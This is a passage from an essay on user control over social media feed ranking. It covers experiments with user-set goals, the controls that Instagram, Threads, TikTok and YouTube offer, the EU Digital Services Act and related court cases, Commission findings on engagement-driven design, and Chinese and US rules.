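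None of these experiments measured whether setting their own goals makes people more or less hostile to the other side. Liu and colleagues' results concern articles, and a reader can become angrier while reading milder news. The experiments also didn't record how long people stay on a feed they have designed. The chronological feed in the 2020 Facebook experiment reduced time on the site, but researchers chose that feed for the users. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early evidence that demoting posts with anti-democratic attitudes didn't measurably reduce engagement. How long people stay probably depends heavily on which goal they choose.

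The experiments did not measure creators' audiences either, but they give some idea of how those audiences would change. The value-ranked feeds on X were in an order almost unrelated to X's own. Two unrelated rankings of 210 posts would, on average, share only about two posts in their top 20 (20 × 20/210 ≈ 1.9). Most of the people whose posts X had put in front of a user would lose their place to somebody else. That isn't necessarily unfair, since there is no special reason to think X's order is right, but it would hurt creators who make a living from their reach.

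Crude controls can also make creators lose readers for the wrong reasons. One of the first people to use Pilot wanted less politics but couldn't find keywords that captured it, so they lowered the ranking of particular authors instead, which would lose those authors readers for everything they wrote. Pilot also labelled accounts whose posts looked machine-written. One participant asked for fewer such posts because of the label, and another wanted to filter by it but also wanted a way to contest mistakes. A human writer labelled by mistake could lose much of their audience without learning why.

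Personal settings might affect people who don't use them, because posts spread through sharing. If a fifth of users blocked a type of post, the average chance of seeing it would fall by about 20 per cent. In Narayanan's simulation, a fall of that size was enough to cut a post's reach tenfold. The real effect would usually be smaller, because the people who block a type of post were probably the least likely to share it. It would be smaller still if only the usual few per cent of users changed their settings.

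### Would the results hold in daily use?

Nobody in these experiments lived with the controls. The longest session lasted about 75 minutes.

| Experiment | People | Time per person | Did they like what they had set or chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values on X | 141 and 250 | About 20 minutes | The researchers did not ask |
| Pilot on Bluesky | 7 and 10 | 60 to 75 minutes | They felt more in control, but half found the full version intrusive |
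| Films, eight rounds | 106 | One sitting | Less than lists that ignored their weights |
| Films, six rounds | 121 | About 15 minutes | Less than lists that ignored their weights |
| Lotteries | 284 | About 22 minutes | They paid slightly more for the better algorithm |
| Political news | 102 | About an hour | They enjoyed it less than voting alone |

Short sessions may make controls look worse than they are. Users need time to learn what a slider does, and those who set up a feed once might benefit for months. In an experiment, they put in all the setup effort but use the result for only a few minutes. This objection applies especially to the film studies, where the combined lists seemed to improve over the rounds relative to the lists based on predicted liking.

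In other ways, the experiments make the controls look better than they would in everyday use. The researchers paid people to use them. On X, participants had to move at least one slider before they could continue, and the news readers saw the sliders automatically after every five articles. Goyal and colleagues' interviewer sometimes suggested features that a participant had not tried. The experiments therefore can't show how many people would use such controls without payment or prompting.

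The participants were also unusual. Liu and colleagues accepted only people who passed a test of political knowledge, and nearly all of Pilot's users worked or studied in STEM. They are probably better than most people at working out what a control does. If they struggled to set a weight or to tell what several sliders had done, a typical user would probably struggle more.

These results are evidence against making everyone set detailed goals. People struggled to keep track of several values at once, preferred films chosen without regard to their weights, and enjoyed news less when they had more sliders. The results favour better defaults, with a real option to change them for the minority who want to. The default shouldn't be the same for everyone, because the MovieLens users did not agree on a best setting. A platform could ask new users to pick out posts they are glad to have seen, estimate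 a starting point from their answers, and show it to them in a form they can correct. The film studies began in much this way, and participants did well when they judged particular films.

The option should be simpler than most of those tested. It should let people set one or two goals at a time, see immediately what has changed, and undo it easily. That would suit what people managed on X and what they asked for in Pilot. Variety should be one of the goals available, since so many people wanted control over it, though the platform would have to find out what they mean by "variety".

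Someone who believes people have a right to set their own goals can accept all of this evidence and still want everyone to have the option, because a right to choose doesn't depend on choosing well. But she should expect most people not to use the option, so the company's default will still determine what they see.

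## What controls platforms offer and what the law requires

Most people keep the default settings, so a company can add controls to its feed without giving up much influence over what users see. Instagram, Threads and TikTok now let people say which subjects they want to see, but rarely let them change the ranking's goal. Even European law, which requires more of platforms than American law does, doesn't oblige them to offer that choice.

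### Settings in the apps

Instagram launched a setting called Your Algorithm for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. The setting shows users an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram thinks they care about, according to the company's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Users can add topics and ask for more or less of each. Instagram labels posts it recommends based on these topics, for example "From Running".

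Threads introduced Dear Algo in February 2026. When a user writes a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, Threads adjusts her feed for three days. Other people can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). In June the app added Your Algo, which works privately and lasts for one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026).

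These short periods suit someone who wants to follow a basketball final or avoid spoilers for a series, but someone who wants less politics for good would have to repeat her request at least 52 times a year. Threads can also reject a request, mainly because the app doesn't allow or recommend that kind of content or doesn't have enough of it yet, according to Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. When Threads accepts a request, the user can't tell how much it counts, because Meta did not disclose how it weighs requests against other signals, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

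TikTok has had sliders for broad subjects such as sport, travel and humour since 2024. In 2025 it added filters that also catch related words, so a user who blocks "remodeling" will see less about "renovation". YouTube relies mainly on older buttons, such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel".

| Platform | Control | What the user can change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Your Algorithm | How much she sees of a subject | Topic control |
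| Threads | Dear Algo and Your Algo | The same, for up to seven days | Topic control |
| TikTok | Topic sliders and keyword filters | How much she sees of a subject | Topic control |
| YouTube | "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" | Whether she sees similar videos, or a channel | Closest to a topic control |
| Facebook and Instagram | Newest-first feed | Whether time or predicted response decides the order | Limited objective control |
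| X | Following tab, sorted by newest | The same | Limited objective control |
| Bluesky | Custom feeds | Who selects the posts, and by what rule | Either, depending on the feed |

A topic control doesn't change the ranking objective, even when it works perfectly. Suppose posts A and B from the first example are both about running, a comment has a weight of 15, and the user asks for more running. If the platform responds by doubling the score of every post about running, A rises from 0.35 to 0.70 and B from 0.68 to 1.36. Both may now rank above posts about cooking, so the user sees more about running, but B still ranks above A because people are more likely to comment on it.

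A newest-first feed changes the objective, but it offers only one alternative. A user can stop Facebook from ranking by predicted engagement, but she can't choose to have posts ranked by what she would later call worth her time. People can also "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days, according to Meta's *User Control*. This changes which posts are eligible, but not how the rest are ranked.

Instagram's new setting lets users name interests such as running, but Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, found that they could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. This gap is surprising because users chose those accounts, and the request would be easy to understand and carry out. Meanwhile, Search Engine Land notes that recommended posts from accounts users don't follow now take up a larger share of the main feed.

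*Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes later experiments that would make the setting easier to find, for instance by letting users drag down the home screen to reach it. Hutchinson says they still don't address some of users' biggest requests. Instagram has a commercial reason to offer topics first, since users who name their interests help the company predict what they will watch.

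### Do the buttons work?

Mozilla tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing if the volunteer was in the control group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos to each group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent.

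A later study found almost the opposite. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one subject, then tested ways to remove that subject from the accounts' recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the videos on that subject from the accounts' home pages, but had little effect on the recommendations that appear next to a video.

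YouTube may have improved the button between the two studies, but the results could also differ because of how it was used. The automated accounts did nothing except reject videos, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube normally, so some of them probably rejected a video and then watched something like it. A system that learns mostly from viewing could give more weight to what they watched than to what they rejected. If so, the button works worst for people who want help because they keep watching the kind of videos they reject.

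Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44 per cent did not know that the "Not interested" button existed.

The European Commission has reached a similar conclusion about TikTok. Its investigators found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's risk report measures these tools by how many people adopt them, not by what happens to their feeds afterwards. TikTok's evidence therefore doesn't answer the Commission's findings, because many people could adopt a tool that has no effect.

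### What the Digital Services Act requires

Two articles of the Digital Services Act deal directly with ranking. Article 27 applies to online platforms other than those run by small companies. A platform must set out the "main parameters" of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. It must also describe "any" options users have for changing the parameters, so a platform that offers no such options can still comply. A platform that offers several ways of ordering posts must let users switch between them at any time, from the part of the app where the posts appear.

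Article 14 requires companies to inform users of significant changes to their terms, and those terms include the main parameters. A company that replaces viewing time with survey answers would therefore probably have to rewrite its description of those parameters and tell users that it had done so, even though Article 27 itself doesn't require an announcement.

This duty is less likely to cover a change in weights. If a platform's terms say that it ranks posts by how likely a user is to like them or comment on them, the terms stay true when the weight of a comment rises from 1 to 15. The same change would make the terms false if they named likes as the most important criterion. A vague description therefore gives a company more freedom to change its ranking, although one that omits the criteria's relative importance arguably already breaches Article 27. Neither article requires a company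 to publish the weights, give notice before changing them, or put the notice in the feed.

Article 38 also requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option in each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess someone, for example by predicting their interests.

Article 38 gives users a choice about their data but not about the feed's objective. When TikTok introduced its unprofiled option in 2023, it said the feed would show videos that were popular where the user lived and around the world. Such a feed can reward engagement as much as the personalised one does, but it uses everyone's engagement instead of the individual user's. Conversely, a feed that learned which posts a user considers worth her time would probably involve profiling, though it might serve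 her goals much better. Article 38 changes the objective only when the company complies by offering something like a newest-first feed.

Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommenders. These duties are also at issue in the Commission's inquiry into X's recommender. A company must assess the risks every year, and again before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It may therefore have to study a large change to its ranking in advance without having to tell users that the change is coming.

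### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in 2025 because Facebook and Instagram made it hard to reach and stay on the feed that isn't based on profiling. An Amsterdam court ruled for the group that October. It ordered Meta to let people switch feeds easily from the place where they see the feed, and to keep their choice when they look at their messages or close the app. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta didn't comply, up to €5 million.

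Meta appealed, but the higher court upheld the whole judgment and doubled the penalty, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's").

The order to remember users' choices may matter more than the easier switch. If an app returns to the company's feed each time it opens, a user who opens it eight times a day has to switch eight times, and forgetting once leaves her in the company's feed. She can still choose, but having to repeat the choice makes her less willing to make it.

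Bits of Freedom then spent months checking whether Meta had obeyed. Meta introduced the changes in phases, and two months after many users had received them, at least 4 per cent still saw the old design. Meta also regularly shows different groups different versions of a screen to find out which works best, so when testers saw an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a fault or a failure to comply. Constant testing can therefore hide breaches of a court order from the people who won it, as well as hiding changes from users.

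By 26 August 2026, Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta "seems" to comply with all the orders. This is fairly good evidence, because the statement is cautious and comes from the side that won. The group still disputes whether Meta complied on time, and Meta has taken the case to the Netherlands' highest court.

The case establishes that a right to another feed includes a right to find it and keep it, but it gives users no say over the personalised feed's goal. Someone who wants recommendations but dislikes Meta's objective must still either accept that objective or go without recommendations.

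### Ranking and liability

Two other European rulings may give companies a financial reason to let users choose. Under the Digital Services Act, a service that only stores users' posts isn't liable for an illegal post if it doesn't know about it and removes it on finding out. *The Algorithm, Singular* (Hof, 2026) gives the example of a false accusation of fraud that a platform's feed shows to a hundred thousand people. The victim can have the post taken down, but she can't get damages from the platform for those views.

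In 2026 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this protection in two joined cases about pornographic websites and an app that warns drivers of police checks. It ruled that an operator controls users' content if, for its own benefit, it uses an algorithm to determine whether, how and "in which order of priority" that content circulates. Such an operator isn't just a host, even if nobody at the company has seen the content. It can also lose its protection against orders to monitor everything it stores.

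Almost every feed ranked by engagement meets this test if it is read broadly. Hof, who is not a lawyer, warns that national courts could read it more narrowly or more broadly. For example, moderation also affects what people see, and it would be perverse for a platform to lose its protection by removing scams.

A court in Frankfurt applied the test on 16 September 2026. Scammers had used Meta's services to impersonate a financial education company. The court held that Meta's advertising auctions and feed algorithms gave it control over distribution. It found Meta liable for damages, although Meta hadn't known of the particular scam.

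The court then said that not every social network would now lose its protection, and distinguished Meta from services that "essentially leave the selection of displayed content to their users". It gave Mastodon and Bluesky as examples, saying that their feeds are purely chronological. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, points out that this is wrong about Bluesky, which has had custom feeds and a personalised feed called Discover since 2023. He thinks the court's reasoning still holds, because a user who picks somebody else's algorithm has also made a selection.

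The court did not decide that point. If other courts accept Hof's argument, an objective control will help a company more than a topic control. A user who asks Instagram for more posts about running still lets Instagram rank posts in its own interest. If she chose the ranking rule herself, Instagram would have a better claim to be following her instructions. That claim would be much weaker if Instagram offered her only five rules that all favoured long visits, or if nearly everyone kept Instagram's own rule because it was the default.

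Liability also has a downside for users. A company that must pay when it promotes harmful posts may stop promoting anything that looks risky, including accurate accusations against powerful people.

### The Commission's case against engagement

The Commission's investigations under Articles 34 and 35 address the ranking objective much more directly than Articles 27 and 38 do. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February and November and against Meta in July, all at least partly about recommenders. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer. If the Commission confirms it, the fine can reach 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

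According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the February finding concerned TikTok's "addictive design", including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission considered the app's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them.

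In July the European Commission made much the same complaint about Facebook and Instagram. It wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The last change would alter the recommender's objective, but the wording doesn't specify a new one. Meta could comply by adding survey answers, limiting how many similar posts appear in a row or giving less weight to viewing time, and users might prefer very different mixtures of these.

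The more specific November finding concerns people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image and are then shown more and more of them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* calls this the "rabbit hole effect". Investigators looked at about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. Martin reports that the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. Officials said they knew of no regulator that had taken such an action before.

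TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check either side's claims. The Commission kept its testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, and companies give the same reason for hiding their ranking weights.

TikTok's published risk report has clear weaknesses. Isola notes that it gives one set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", from excessive use to dangerous challenges. It rates the risk "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. The main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but the report doesn't specify how much repetition the software allows. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures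 don't measure how often users see several sad videos in a row that break no rules.

TikTok has also run experiments with such safeguards. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. That group included Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had been showing him many videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him. But withholding a feature that a company believes prevents harm requires a much better reason than comparing two harmless layouts does, and the case for asking users' consent is stronger.

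The Commission's demand that TikTok follow users' explicit wishes is close to the opposite of paternalism, since it would make the company pay more attention to what people say they want. Turning off autoplay by default is a nudge, and Meta's test of hidden like counts suggests it would be a powerful one, but anyone who wants autoplay can turn it back on. It would be paternalistic to impose a break that users can't dismiss, or to break up a run of videos that an adult had asked for, because either would override users' wishes for their own good.

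These demands can conflict. If TikTok showed dieting videos to the user with an eating disorder who asks for them, it would follow the Commission's advice on explicit preferences but might fail to reduce the risk the Commission identified. Articles 34 and 35 require effective measures but don't specify whose judgement should prevail.

The generality of those articles is also a legal weakness. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis of the Meta finding is contestable and that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. The Act does require companies to consider recommender design when they assess risks, so the Commission's interest in ranking has a basis in the text. It is less clear whether a duty to reduce risks extends to replacing the objective of a lawful feed, and the EU's courts may have to decide.

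In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend posts to children. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, the Act's safety rules would apply to every user unless the company had established that the user was over 18. Many adults who never proved their age could therefore get the children's feed. Because the ban would cover only sole reliance on engagement, a platform could comply with its letter and change almost nothing by drawing 99 per cent of a post's score from predicted engagement and 1 per cent from a survey.

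### China and the United States

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, come closer than the EU's to requiring companies to state a goal. Providers must tell users that an algorithm is making recommendations and publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. They must let users turn off personalised recommendations or offer an option that doesn't target their characteristics. They must also let users select or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. Deleting tags gives users some control over topics, but the rules don't let them choose the algorithm's purpose.

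Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the state and report changes to the registered information within ten working days. The same rules require providers to promote "mainstream" values and forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction. The government thus protects users from some of their own engagement, but it also sets part of the feed's goal. Lazar sees this as the danger of letting states run public communication.

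The United States has no general federal equivalent of Articles 27 and 38. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a platform would take a legal risk if it announced one ranking goal and pursued another. Announcing no goal would usually be safer, which gives platforms a reason not to disclose one.

To protect children, California and New York adopted laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Like Article 38, these laws regulate the use of information about the user rather than the objective of the ranking. Companies have challenged such laws on free-speech grounds, relying partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, but in 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law.

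American courts disagree about who is responsible for a recommendation. A federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. In 2024 one appeals court held, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, that the law did not protect TikTok's own recommendations. The court reasoned that if choosing and ordering posts is a platform's expression, as *Moody* suggests, the platform can be held liable for it. In 2025 another appeals court was more protective of Facebook's ranking, in *M.P. v. Meta*. A company that ranks posts for its own purposes can therefore defend the ranking as its speech when a state tries to regulate it, but that argument may hurt the company when an injured user sues. In Europe, the company has more reason to show that the user chose the ranking.
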